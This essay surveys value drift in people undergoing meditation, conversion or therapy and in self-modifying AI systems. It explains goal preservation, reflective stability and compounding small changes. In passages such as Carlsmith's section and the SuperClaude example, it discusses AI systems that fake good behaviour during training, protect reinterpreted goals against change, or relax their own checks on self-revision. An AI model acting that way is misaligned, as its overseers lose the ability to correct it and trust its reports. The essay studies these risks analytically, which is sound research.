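# Meditation, Religious Conversion and Therapy as Evidence about Value Drift in People and AI

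## Value drift and deliberate self-change

Value drift is a change in what an agent cares about for its own sake that the agent did not intend, or that its earlier self would have rejected if informed. It may occur in people who set out to change what they want through meditation, religious conversion or psychotherapy. It may also occur in AI systems, some of which can now reflect on their goals, rewrite their own instructions or produce the training that changes them. It is an open question whether their original values would survive this.

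Suppose a lawyer takes up meditation mainly to stop caring so much about her rank among her colleagues. Three years later she no longer notices who made partner, so the practice has done what she wanted. But she also no longer cares much whether her clients win. She never wanted that change, and she probably wouldn't have started meditating if she had known about it. This second change is drift, even though it came from the same practice and she now feels fine about it.

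*Value change* is the neutral term for any lasting change in what an agent cares about for its own sake, welcome or not. The lawyer's present contentment is her *later approval*, the changed agent's judgement that its change was good. How much later approval proves is a matter of dispute, since the person who gives it is the person whom the practice changed. (Usage varies. Some writers call any change of values "drift", and others keep the word for a fading of altruistic motivation.)

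Value change and value drift both concern *final values*, the things an agent wants for their own sake. An *instrumental value* is something the agent wants as a means to something else. If the lawyer cared about rank only because partners earn more and she had school fees to pay, she would lose interest once the fees stopped, without any change in her final values. To an observer, this would look the same as a change in final values, because in both cases she stops chasing promotion.

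On the first evening she has a *second-order desire*, a desire about her own desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made the idea famous in a 1971 paper, where he argued that the capacity to form such desires sets persons apart from other creatures. Levine's example, in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*, is wanting a chocolate chip cookie while wishing one did not. Frankfurt's own example was the unwilling addict, who craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving. Someone Frankfurt calls a "wanton" may also have conflicting desires but has no preference about which of them he acts on. On this view, as Pomona College summarizes it for its students, a person has free will when the desire that moves her to act is the one she wants to be moved by.

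The account explains why the lawyer's indifference to rank counts as her own achievement. It is less helpful on her indifference to clients. If the practice also removed her wish to be someone who cares about clients, her desires are consistent again, and none of them conflicts with her indifference. In later lectures, Frankfurt (2005) emphasized a different problem, which is that the inner division that lets people disapprove of their own feelings also impairs their spontaneity and often leaves them distressed by what they find.

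Some people want to change their behavior but not necessarily their desires. The philosopher Greenspan writes that, when she smoked, she would have been perfectly happy to give up the habit and keep the desire. A study that counted cigarettes would have counted that as a complete success, even though her values hadn't changed.

### Distress, traits, beliefs and values

Research on deliberate self-change often runs together four things that can move separately.

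Distress can occur without a change in values. A meditator who has panic attacks on a retreat has suffered an *adverse effect*, an unpleasant or harmful experience that people attribute to a practice, but she may go home with her values unchanged. The lawyer's values, by contrast, drifted painlessly. Counts of adverse effects are therefore a poor guide to how often values change.

Personality traits are harder to separate from values, because the same word can name either. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, use the example of kindness. A person has the trait if she tends to act kindly, and holds the value if being kind is an important motive for her. Some psychologists regard values as surface expressions of traits, and some evidence supports them, since traits predict later values better than the reverse.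 But traits are more closely related to well-being, and values to religiosity and voting. The two also differ in stability. Lake and colleagues surveyed 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart, and found that the values people ranked high were more stable than the ones they ranked low, whereas a trait was about equally stable whether it was strong or weak. About three in five of the original panel had dropped out by the second survey, and those who remained were older and valued excitement less, so the sample probably overrepresents settled people.

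Brewer observes in working notes that many apparent differences of value are differences of belief about the world. Someone who gives up meat after learning how farms treat animals may have cared about suffering all along. Brewer also distinguishes conceptual clarification, in which a person still cares about fairness, for example, but finds that she was confused about what it includes. Religious conversions are hard to classify. A convert who now gives to the poor because God commands it may have acquired a new final value, or she may have always wanted to do what is right and changed her mind about what that is. If she later lost that belief, whether she stopped giving would help distinguish the two possibilities.

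Definitions of values themselves also differ. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory dominates the field, defines values as beliefs, closely linked to feeling, about which goals are desirable. People need not want these goals for their own sake. His list includes wealth, for example, which most people presumably want for what it buys.

### How researchers measure values

*A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, which Schwartz wrote for the European Social Survey, sorts human values into ten broad types and arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. One axis of the circle runs from openness to change (independence, novelty) to conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and the other from self-enhancement (power, achievement) to self-transcendence (the welfare of others). On this theory, the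 way people rank their values guides their actions, because almost any act serves some values and works against others. Going to church, for example, may express tradition but mean giving up some pleasure and novelty.

In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate several dozen items, such as social justice, as guiding principles in their lives. *On being better than average in values* describes the scale, which runs from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The Portrait Values Questionnaire is simpler and does not mention values. Respondents read short descriptions of a person ("Being very successful is important to her") and rate how much that person is like them. Because some people rate everything highly, Schwartz recommends correcting for each respondent's average. This makes the scores relative, so in studies of change, a person who comes to care much more about one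 thing will appear to care less about the rest, even if she does not.

All of this depends on self-report, and Schwartz raises the worry that people may profess values they don't hold. He replies that the scores relate as predicted to choices of career, voting and religious observance, and that in Finland and Israel people's tendency to present themselves favourably did not correlate with their ratings. This is a decent reply for ordinary surveys, but it is weaker for someone who has spent a year in a community that talks constantly about compassion, because they may have learned to talk about compassion faster than they became compassionate.

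Asking other people helps somewhat. *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five* (Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues, 2014) compared people's descriptions of their own values with descriptions by others who knew them. The median correlation was .47 for the four broad groups of values and .51 for the Big Five personality traits, where 0 would be no agreement and 1 perfect agreement. A spouse can therefore help check a meditator's account of herself, though perhaps not if the spouse joined the same group.

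Conduct is a blunt test of a person's values, though it may look like the best one. In *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022) reviewed studies that related general moral values to particular acts. The correlations did not exceed .2 to .3, which means that values accounted for at most 4–9% of the differences in behaviour. In their explanation, a value affects behaviour only if the person notices that it bears on the situation, judges that it outweighs the other values in play, forms an intention and then acts. They imagine a civil servant who puts fairness above loyalty and refuses to rush a friend's permit. If that friend and a stranger were drowning and he could save only one, he would save his friend rather than toss a coin to be fair.

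The link between values and behaviour is probably stronger for people who care most about the value. In earlier work that Lake and colleagues cite, the importance of tradition correlated with traditional behaviour two years later at .66 near the top of the scale and at .20 near the bottom. But studies in this literature usually measure behaviour by self-report too. In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) asked 703 people how often they had done each of 209 everyday acts, and in a second study participants reported their behaviour in real time. *The Relation Between Human Values and Perceived Situation Characteristics in Everyday Life* describes the link as weak or even absent for behaviour measured without self-report.

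Even with a good instrument, whether values seem to have changed can depend on which of three measures is used. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people for twelve years. The average importance of hedonism stayed almost flat, but the correlation between people's ranks on hedonism in 2008 and 2020 was only .43, so many had moved up or down relative to one another. They also compared each person's own ordering of nine values at the start and at the end. The median correlation was .70, which is fairly steady, but for a quarter of the sample it was below .47.

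Some of that movement is measurement noise. People's rankings on hedonism correlated at .50 between 2008 and 2009, and values don't change that much in a year. The drop from .50 to .43 over the following eleven years is a better guide to real change than the gap between .43 and a perfect correlation of 1. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* reports similar correlations in German panel data, about .5 between surveys when the participants were young and higher later on. A study of a practice has to find more movement than this, preferably against a comparison group, before we can credit the practice with any effect.

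Meditators' average concern for others can stay the same even if half of them care more and half care less. Behaviour may not match either measure. A convert's priorities may reverse while her job and children keep her daily life much the same. Greenspan's smoker could have changed her daily life without changing her priorities.

### Terms from AI research

A language model is a program that generates text. Its *weights* are numerical parameters that help determine its output, according to the *Glossary* of NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. Training sets the weights. Developers first pre-train the model on very large amounts of text, then shape it into an assistant through *post-training*. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes the two stages that post-training usually involves. Supervised fine-tuning has the model imitate example answers, and preference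 optimisation then makes it more likely to give the kind of answer that people preferred in comparisons.

A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) classes it as an input to the model, whereas the weights are part of the model and usually stay fixed after release. An AI system can therefore change itself by changing either its prompt or its weights. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, which started blank, and notes that the trained base beneath those prompts could not be inspected by anyone outside the companies. Rewriting a prompt may be more like writing down a resolution than changing one's values.

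*Self-directed training* is training in which an AI system chooses or produces the data, feedback or edits that change its weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues built a model that writes its own training examples and update instructions, which then make lasting changes to its weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model diagnosed its own failures and directly edited the weights behind them, and its accuracy rose by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had not seen. Both experiments aimed to improve knowledge and skill, but the same methods could also change values.

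Bhatia and colleagues define a model's value on a topic, such as immigration, as the average probability that its answers support, oppose or stay neutral on it. They call any shift in these probabilities during training "value drift", whether or not anyone intended it. Schwartz warned against inferring basic priorities from opinions on particular issues, since several values can lie behind one opinion, and his warning seems to apply to models too. Other researchers start from the values and examine behavior. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) describes coding agents with written statements of openness or conservation, the names of two of Schwartz's poles.

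*Goal preservation* is an agent's tendency to protect its current goals because it would serve them less well if its goals changed. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) traces the argument to Steve Omohundro, who held in 2008 that any intelligent system would have this drive. A value has *reflective stability* if its holder would keep it when free to examine and change it. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to any property that an AI system would preserve if it could modify itself. A stable value is not necessarily good, since a cruel value could also be stable.

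### Three readings of self-directed change

People who have studied or undergone deliberate self-change interpret it in three ways. Some think people mostly change their habits, beliefs and means, while their final values last because those values guide the change. Others think a person can lose a final value without noticing, because a practice can erode both the value and the concern that would have alerted her to the loss. Others think some changes are improvements, and that a person can end up with better values, including some her earlier self would have rejected.

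They disagree about how far values move, a factual question that the instruments answer only roughly. They also disagree about how well a person can foresee the change. Some philosophers hold that conversion and similar experiences are *transformative experiences*, which change a person's preferences and which she cannot fully imagine beforehand. If so, the lawyer could not have given informed consent on the first evening, and it is strange to ask what her earlier self would have said "if informed".

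People and AI systems that take part in changing themselves may not fully control the direction of the change. The lawyer decided to meditate, but her teacher chose the instructions. Therapists may draw their clients' values towards their own without either intending it. An AI system that writes its own training data still works inside a process that a developer set up, and its judgement of what counts as a better self comes from earlier training.

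The most open of these questions is whether we can learn anything about AI from people. People change slowly, and their bodies and families keep much of their lives stable. Nobody can question the lawyer as she was before she first meditated, but a developer who has kept a model's old weights can ask both versions the same question.

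## The case that core values survive self-directed change

People deciding how to change themselves have to judge the options by what they care about now, since they have no other standard. By that standard, an option that would leave them caring about something else will usually look bad, while one that makes them calmer or better informed may look good. This is the main reason to expect core values to survive deliberate change, and writers on AI have stated it precisely.

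### The goal-preservation argument

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, considers a system that can rewrite its own software. It chooses actions, including rewrites of itself, by predicting their results and scoring those results by its present goals. A rewrite matters more than most actions because it affects everything the system does afterwards. If it changes the system's goals, the future the system produces will probably score badly on the present ones. So the system has a reason to refuse changes to its goals and to accept changes that only make it better at achieving them. In Omohundro's example, an arsonist gets an agent that loves books to adopt the goal of burning them, and the agent then works against what it used to protect.

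In economics, a *utility function* scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them. An agent whose current utility function is U, when choosing how to change itself, picks the change m with the highest expected value of U, or E[U | m]. How much the changed agent would like the results by its new standard doesn't affect the choice. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality*, imagine an AI that makes paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. It judges each goal by how many paperclips would result, so it will probably keep making paperclips.

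Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, restricts the argument to final goals, since an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns. He adds that for software, which can copy itself and switch bodies, preserving its goals may matter more than preserving any particular body or copy. Goal preservation is still commonly proposed as a goal useful to almost any agent, according to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Everitt and colleagues formalized the argument and found that it holds only if the agent foresees what a change would do to it and judges the future by its current utility function.

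To see how much protection this gives, suppose the book-loving agent expects to save 100,000 books if it stays as it is. An upgrade would let it save 150,000, but with probability p the upgrade also erases its interest in books, and then it saves none. Accepting would save an expected (1 − p) × 150,000 books and declining would save 100,000, so the agent should accept if p is below one in three.

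The break-even risk depends on how bad the altered goals are. If the altered agent would burn 150,000 books, accepting the upgrade is worth 150 − 300p thousand books, and the agent should accept only if the risk p is below one in six. If the altered agent would only care less about books and still save 75,000, the agent should accept any risk up to two in three. In general, the break-even probability is (B − A) / (B − C), where A is the value of staying the same, B is the value of the upgrade with goals intact, and C is its value with goals altered, all judged by the agent's current goals.

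A rational agent will therefore risk its values if the expected gain is large enough, and it may do so repeatedly. Suppose each upgrade multiplies the number of books the agent can save by 1.5 but carries a one-in-five risk that it loses all interest in books. Each upgrade is a good bet, because it multiplies the expected number of books saved by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. But after five upgrades, the chance that the agent still cares about books is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

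Omohundro expects such systems to study themselves in detail and deliberate carefully before changing anything. In the example, if an inspection cut the risk from 20% to 1%, the first upgrade would be worth 148,500 books instead of 120,000, so the agent should be willing to give up as many as 28,500 books for the inspection. After five upgrades at the lower risk, the chance that its interest in books was intact would be 95%. The argument is therefore strongest for agents that can examine themselves well using few resources. The lawyer can't do that, but she can try a weekend retreat before a long one and talk to people who have meditated for years.

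### People with several goals

People care about many things at once, and Herd, Read and colleagues observe in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* that people change their preferences "remarkably freely". They learn to like exotic foods, switch parties, and take up drugs they used to hate. Yet people who revise major beliefs often keep most of their values. The chapter borrows Pärnpuu's example of a Christian who loses his faith but still thinks it worthwhile to help the poor. He may now appeal to a moral philosophy or to common decency, so his view of why he should help has changed, and perhaps his view of how.

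Herd and colleagues think this happens because a means to a goal can become valued for itself. The Christian at first helped the poor in order to obey God and reach heaven. Because she so often associated helping with those goals, it became rewarding in itself and stayed rewarding after the goals were gone. If they are right, someone who keeps giving to the poor after losing her faith may not have cared about the poor for their own sake when she converted. She may have come to care later, which would be a value change, although a welcome one.

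The chapter also describes a related proposal by Richard Loosemore, in which a very large number of concepts each carry some motivational force. If the agent comes to understand one of them differently, its overall motivation changes little because the others stay the same. This fits ordinary experience fairly well. A person who wants to help others usually has friends who expect it of her, memories of having done it and a picture of herself as someone who does, and changing her religious beliefs doesn't change most of these. We can't tell from one imagined Christian how common such stability is, and surveys of actual converts are better evidence.

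Bostrom discusses people who change a final value on purpose. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to love it for its own sake, even if she doesn't particularly like children when she decides. She might already want to become a person who cares about someone else in that way. Bostrom's more general example is an agent whose final goal is to become motivated by compassion. A person who takes up meditation for that reason does acquire a new final value, but she acquires it because of a value she already had. Those who argue that core values survive self-directed change can accept a good deal of change in people's values, as long as it is prompted by values they already hold.

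### Motives that protect themselves

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, describes how an agent could come to protect its values even though nobody gave it a fixed goal. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, developers reward a robot for approaching diamonds. The rewards build up what Turner calls a *shard*, a learned motive that makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. At first the diamond shard is little more than a reflex. The robot also develops shards for winning games, gaining power and pleasing people, but diamonds are present every time it receives a reward, so the diamond shard grows strongest and comes to influence most decisions.

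Eventually the robot can predict how further training will change it. If a plan would weaken its interest in diamonds, the robot predicts that the plan will lead to fewer diamonds, and the diamond shard makes the robot less likely to choose it. The robot might also set tripwires that restore an earlier version of itself if its motives begin to shift. Turner admits to making up many of the details and leaves open how the diamond shard would keep other shards from removing it.

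People may have a cruder form of this protection. In *peligrietzer's shortform*, a forum user considers someone who takes ketamine before studying mathematics and finds it very rewarding. One good experience gives her only a weak motive to do it again. But she has also learned what the habit would imply for things she already cares about strongly, and those older motives easily outweigh the new one. She doesn't have to think about her values for this to work.

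This is plausible for a single experience. But a daily practice in a community that praises progress gives a new motive hundreds of chances to grow, and it may be strong before anything conflicts with the person's older motives. Those motives also can't prevent a consequence the person doesn't foresee, such as the lawyer's indifference to her clients.

### Whether people fit the argument

The blogger nostalgebraist objects to the goal-preservation argument's picture of the mind, in which a fixed goal directs a planner whose only function is to achieve it. But people use much the same faculties to decide what to want as to work out how to get it, and a conclusion about either question can change their answer to the other.

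Herd and colleagues cite research on decision-making that supports the same conclusion. People seem to predict specific outcomes and check them against their goals in only some of their decisions. In the rest, they rely on a learned sense of what has been rewarding before, which takes less effort. Herd and colleagues illustrate why this matters with an imaginary device that would keep its user in ecstasy without harming her health. Someone who asks what would become of her current projects will refuse it, while someone who adds up her future rewards will accept. Most people are probably drawn to both choices, so they meet the second of Everitt and colleagues' conditions only part of the time.

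So if human values are stable, the goal-preservation argument explains at most part of their stability. The objection is much weaker against the account of the Christian who loses his faith, because that account relies on how things become rewarding and would hold even for someone who never compared their possible future selves.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) challenges the argument even for ideally rational agents, holding that an agent who abandons a goal has not necessarily been irrational. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer wants a blue wall, so she never neglects a goal she has at the time.

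A critic in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and must press the button to get that. One of the paper's authors answers that an agent may foresee that her goal will fail and regard this as irrelevant, because she will no longer have the goal by then.

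Another participant expresses the difference in two formulas. An agent can maximize the sum over time of V₀(sₜ), which scores each future state of the world sₜ by the agent's current values, or the sum of Vₜ(sₜ), which scores each state by the values the agent will have then. An agent that follows the second formula would want to switch immediately to goals that are very easy to satisfy. The critic seems right about most of what people care about. A parent who wants her child to be safe would not think the problem solved if she stopped caring. But the paper does show that the argument needs an assumption about what kind of goals an agent has, and that this assumption doesn't follow from rationality alone.

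### Giving up a goal in order to serve it

An agent can sometimes serve its present goals best by changing them. Miller and colleagues explain that this is likely when the agent needs others to treat it well and they can see at least part of what it wants. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one has visibly altered itself so that it would hate to receive less than $80, the other will probably let it have $80. If both do this, they get nothing. An agent may also make itself averse to breaking promises so that others will believe the ones it makes.

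Threats work in a similar way. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a being that can read a paperclip-making AI's source code and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The being would detect faked obedience, so the AI may get more paperclips by really changing its values. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a system so poor that it accepts payment to make promoting a marketer's products one of its own goals.

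In all these cases the agent follows the rule of the original argument and compares futures by its present values. Here this comparison favors giving up some of those values, and the results can be terrible by the agent's original standard. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that form an alliance. To make it binding, each adopts the other's goal and gives the two equal weight. A powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their new, mixed values, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace are worth more than all the paperclips, so they agree, and the former paperclip maximizer ends up hating paperclips.

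The AI agreed to both changes, and each looked good by the values it had at the time. But it would have rejected the outcome at the start, so its values had drifted. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent accept a change only if it looks good by every utility function the agent has ever had. Under that rule, the AI would have refused the third AI's terms and perhaps fought a war. People can't rewrite their motives on request, but they could drift in a similar way. A woman who joins her husband's church to keep the peace might come to share its values and then judge the next change by them.

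### Slow change and competing goals

The goal-preservation argument applies when an agent considers a change, foresees its effects and refuses it. But much change comes from learning, without anyone deciding on it. Herd and colleagues describe *representation drift*, in which an agent keeps its goal but comes to understand the goal's terms differently. A person who wants to protect pets might decide that cows count as pets. An AI system that sets out to make people happy in conventional ways might conclude, after learning more, that it should forcibly give them heroin.

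Herd and colleagues think designers face a tradeoff. Goals fixed in advance can't drift by association, but the system is more likely to misinterpret them as it learns. Values that spread by association, as they do in people, are less prone to misinterpretation but do drift. The process that keeps the former Christian helping the poor also lets people become absorbed in stamp collecting while their neighbors go hungry, and it may keep him helping only as long as helping feels rewarding.

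When an agent has several goals, it is also unclear which of them it will use to judge a change. The lawyer cares about her clients, her rank and her peace of mind, and on a tired evening peace of mind may most influence whether she signs up for another retreat. In Turner's story, the robot's shards eventually merge into one stable set of values, but only the shards active at the time shape the result, and the strongest shape it most. A weaker value could be lost in the merger, even though the robot was protecting "its values" throughout.

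Suppose the lawyer's concern for her clients fades by 3% a year. Each January she compares herself with who she was a year earlier and finds little to object to. After twenty years she has lost almost half of that concern, and she made each comparison using values that had already weakened.

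## The case that self-directed change can lose values unnoticed

Goal preservation does little to protect the lawyer's values, because the less she cares about her clients, the less reason she has to defend the concern that remains. According to the second reading of self-directed change, values can disappear this way even though the agent approves of every step.

### How present preferences guide reflection

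Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this case about AI in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are responding to the argument that, because people reflect on what they want and sometimes correct it, a sufficiently intelligent AI might notice and repair flaws in its goals. They reply that an agent will use its current preferences to decide what counts as a flaw.

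The main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, but people who think hard about their lives don't resolve to donate as much sperm or as many eggs as they can. They would rather have a few children and love them. Evolution didn't make people care about spreading their genes above all else, or even wish they did. If developers try to make an AI kind and get something slightly different, the AI will likewise revise itself according to what it cares about.

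Small early differences can then lead to very different end points, because each revision changes the standard for the next. Yudkowsky and Soares know several people who trace their adult philosophy to a single thought they had one day at about age six, and who doubt they would have had the same thought later. This is weak evidence, since childhood memories are unreliable and nobody saw how these people would otherwise have turned out. Many starting points may also lead to much the same conclusions, and the more often that happens, the weaker the argument.

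Curiosity is their clearest example of a value that reflection might remove. An impulse to explore is useful to a mind that can't yet work out which questions are worth asking. A more capable mind can estimate how much an answer would improve its decisions and how much work it would take to find, so the impulse becomes a crude substitute for that estimate. People would keep the impulse anyway because they enjoy being curious, but an AI that has it and isn't fond of it may remove it.

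Such a loss would be hard to notice because nothing else gets worse. The AI still investigates every question that matters to its remaining goals, perhaps more efficiently than before. Something similar could happen to the lawyer, who used to lie awake before a trial worrying about her client. After a year of meditation, she decides that worry is just an inefficient reminder to prepare and replaces it with a checklist, which improves her preparation. But worrying may have been a large part of how she cared about her clients, and the checklist works equally well for a lawyer who doesn't care about them.

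People have some protection against such losses because they grow attached to their own impulses, as the former Christian did to helping the poor. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to have quirks that nobody can predict. If they are right, nobody can be very confident that an AI would discard its curiosity either.

### Goals that endorse themselves

An AI that keeps making wrong predictions about biology experiments will probably want to fix the problem, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this AI with one that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 meters tall. When the second AI examines its goal, it sees that having the goal leads to more giant cheesecakes, which is what it wants. They call such a goal *self-endorsing*. They expect that an AI that keeps modifying itself will eventually reach a *reflective equilibrium*, in which its core preferences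 hardly change. It would then have no reason to consider those preferences defective, just as most people see no defect in loving their families.

Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, had an entry on Yudkowsky's more general term for this, *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*. The term describes a property of an agent that could take either of two forms, where the agent would choose to keep whichever form it has. Final goals are the standard example, because of goal preservation. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, and a paperclip maximizer would refuse to start caring about human flourishing.

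This matters to developers because it separates faults that an AI will probably repair from faults that it won't. A self-improving AI that plays poker badly or doesn't understand general relativity should get better at both as it becomes more intelligent, but an AI with the wrong goal will keep it. Yudkowsky thinks an AI would also keep bad *priors*, the probabilities it starts from before it sees any evidence, and some bad rules for making decisions.

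A commenter on Arbital accepts the concept but thinks developers could avoid the problem by building a system that defers to human judgment and adopts whatever goals and decision rules people would endorse after reflection. The reply is that such a system must predict human judgments, and it may learn a simple rule that matches them in training but fails later. For example, it might learn to multiply the size of a benefit by its probability. This works in ordinary cases, but someone could manipulate the system by promising it a tiny chance of an astronomically large benefit. The commenter thinks methods that developers need anyway would prevent most such failures, and the two don't reach agreement.

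A reflectively consistent degree of freedom doesn't cause drift by itself. Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, so he remains a pacifist. But if his values changed for some other reason, reflection wouldn't bring the old ones back.

### Many small changes

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. He would still be very peaceful, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity, so he accepts. Then he gets the same offer again. The original Gandhi might want to stop after five pills, because he is sure he would still act as a pacifist at 95% of his old reluctance. But after five pills he cares slightly less about pacifism, and 90% seems fine to him. If every version of Gandhi is comfortable going five points lower, he eventually becomes a murderer, which the original would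 have refused at any price.

Suppose each change keeps 95% of what mattered to the agent just before it. After n changes, 0.95ⁿ of the original remains, which is about 60% after ten changes, 36% after twenty and 8% after fifty. The 95% is an invented figure, used only to illustrate how small losses compound, and it isn't clear what it would mean to measure "36% of what mattered".

Gandhi needed a bribe, but an agent could also go wrong through changes it regards as moral improvements. Armstrong imagines seven versions of himself, the first of whom wants to care more about other people. The second does care more about them, and extends some of his concern to animals. The third sees no reason to favor humans and gives all sentient creatures equal weight. Sentience is hard to define, so the fourth values all living things. Viruses blur the boundary of life, so the fifth decides to value everything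 worthwhile, including art, and the sixth concludes that everything is worthwhile. The seventh is distressed that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks, and decides to destroy all life.

Armstrong thinks this sequence is possible but not inevitable. He doesn't think the seventh version's values are any better for having developed from his own, since torture could also make him accept almost any values. One reader objects that the fifth version's plan is circular, because "everything worthwhile" doesn't tell him what is worthwhile, and that someone who became more intelligent at each step should have noticed this. This is a good objection to Armstrong's sequence, but it applies less to Gandhi, whose only mistake is not thinking ahead to the next offer.

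### Strict and loose preservation

Someone might instead agree to a long process in advance and try to protect her values while it lasts. The philosopher Carlsmith discusses this in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training to gain power later. He imagines himself as a long-lived altruist with no interest in stacking bricks. A trillionaire offers him many billions of dollars to stack bricks in the desert for a million years, while a machine adjusts his brain. The machine makes him more likely to repeat what he just did when he stacks better than expected, and less likely when he stacks worse. He would like to spend the money on altruistic projects, but he may no longer want to by the time he gets it.

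The altruist could try to keep his values by stacking as well as he can. His wish to earn money for others would then already be producing the best stacking he can do, so the machine would improve his skill and leave his motives alone. Carlsmith calls the corresponding claim about AI, that its goals basically stop changing at this point, the *crystallization hypothesis*. Carlsmith doubts it, because the argument for it works best if goals and skills are in separate parts of the mind. The altruist's tastes, habits and patterns of attention probably contribute to both. After a million years he might well love the finer points of bricklaying and feel revulsion at a misplaced brick, since both feelings would help him stack.

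On a looser version of the hypothesis, the agent's goals change somewhat but remain close enough for the bargain to be worthwhile. In Carlsmith's example, training changes an AI that wants paperclips into one that wants blue paperclips. The new AI wastes some resources on paint, but the original would still much prefer it to an AI with unrelated goals. He also imagines an animal rights activist, attached to a similar machine, who works on a factory farm for decades to earn money for animal charities. She may become hardened to the animals around her, but her plan has worked if she still donates the money, whereas the altruist's plan has failed if he comes back caring only about bricks.

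Carlsmith is unsure how large the changes would be. He suspects that if the pressure to perform is strong, a goal that keeps changing at all will probably change a lot, until it takes whatever form gets the most reward. He also raises a different worry, which he credits to Katja Grace. An AI system with the secret goal of making paperclips and another with the secret goal of making staples might perform equally well in training, each in order to gain power later. Training then wouldn't favor either goal, so one could turn into the other without affecting performance.

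Loose preservation is a sensible policy for a single bargain, because someone who tolerated no change in her values would have to avoid new books and new friends. But Gandhi's policy was also loose, and it failed because each version of him decided what was close enough. Similarly, if the trillionaire offered the altruist a second million years, the altruist would already love bricks when he decided whether to accept.

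### An agent that reasons about its goals

In 2025 Herd described how an AI could end up with unexpected goals without any gradual erosion. He imagines SuperClaude, a helpful and ethical AI agent that reasons at length and has some long-term memory. While collecting product reviews for a user, it finishes sorting the real ones from the fakes and asks itself why it was doing that. It recalls that it was evaluating the product because the user asked. It may then hand over the results, but it may also ask why it follows users' requests. Its training has taught it to clarify the purpose of each subgoal, because an agent that misunderstands the purpose often does useless work. The same habit could lead it to question its highest goals.

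SuperClaude may conclude that it should be helpful, harmless and honest, as its makers intended. But it may instead conclude that "helpfulness" only ever meant following suggestions in the text it receives, that it can choose goals without any humans, or that harmlessness matters most and requires it to force people to be safe. It might decide by imagining situations unlike any in its training, such as being in charge of the world. Its memory could make the conclusion permanent. Once it realizes that its goals might change again, it has a reason to protect them, so it could end up preserving the new interpretation.

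Not all of these outcomes would be value drift. If SuperClaude discovers that training gave it strange goals from the start, its values haven't changed, and its makers misunderstood them. If it cared about what its users intended and then argued itself out of caring, its values have drifted. The two cases could look identical from outside. Herd thinks the outcome is very hard to predict.

### Comparing with the starting point

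The figure of 36% after twenty changes is correct only if every change is a loss and nothing reverses it. If ten of the changes increased what mattered by 5% and ten reduced it by 5%, about 98% would remain. If all twenty were losses but the agent recovered a tenth of what was missing after each one, about 70% would remain, and further changes would hardly lower it. An agent could also compare itself with its starting point before each change and refuse any change that would leave less than 80%. It would then accept four changes and refuse the fifth.

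Researchers can make this kind of comparison with AI. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tracked how far a small language model moved from its initial state over up to 20 rounds of self-improvement. The distance rose at first and generally leveled off by the fifth round, although it trended upward in about a third of the tasks. They measured distance by changes in the wording, structure and meaning of the model's answers, which are at best indirect signs of its values. Stroganov found that a shared core of values persisted when models rewrote their own prompts. Neither result fits very well with the idea that drift compounds steadily, but both experiments were short.

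A comparison can also miss the loss. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that a program can get worse at every update while an automatic test correctly records an improvement each time. Suppose a timed test has 20 tasks, and the first program can solve them all but is too slow to score any points. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. After ten updates it scores 10, but those 10 tasks are the only ones it can still solve. This requires no cheating and no error in the test. A test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend running one from time to time.

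Their proof concerns performance, but a check on values could fail in the same way. If the lawyer's firm reviews only her preparation and her results, it will approve of the checklist. An AI that revises itself may also change the check. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a revised system may relax its criteria for accepting further revisions, so a guarantee that held for one version needs checking again for the next.

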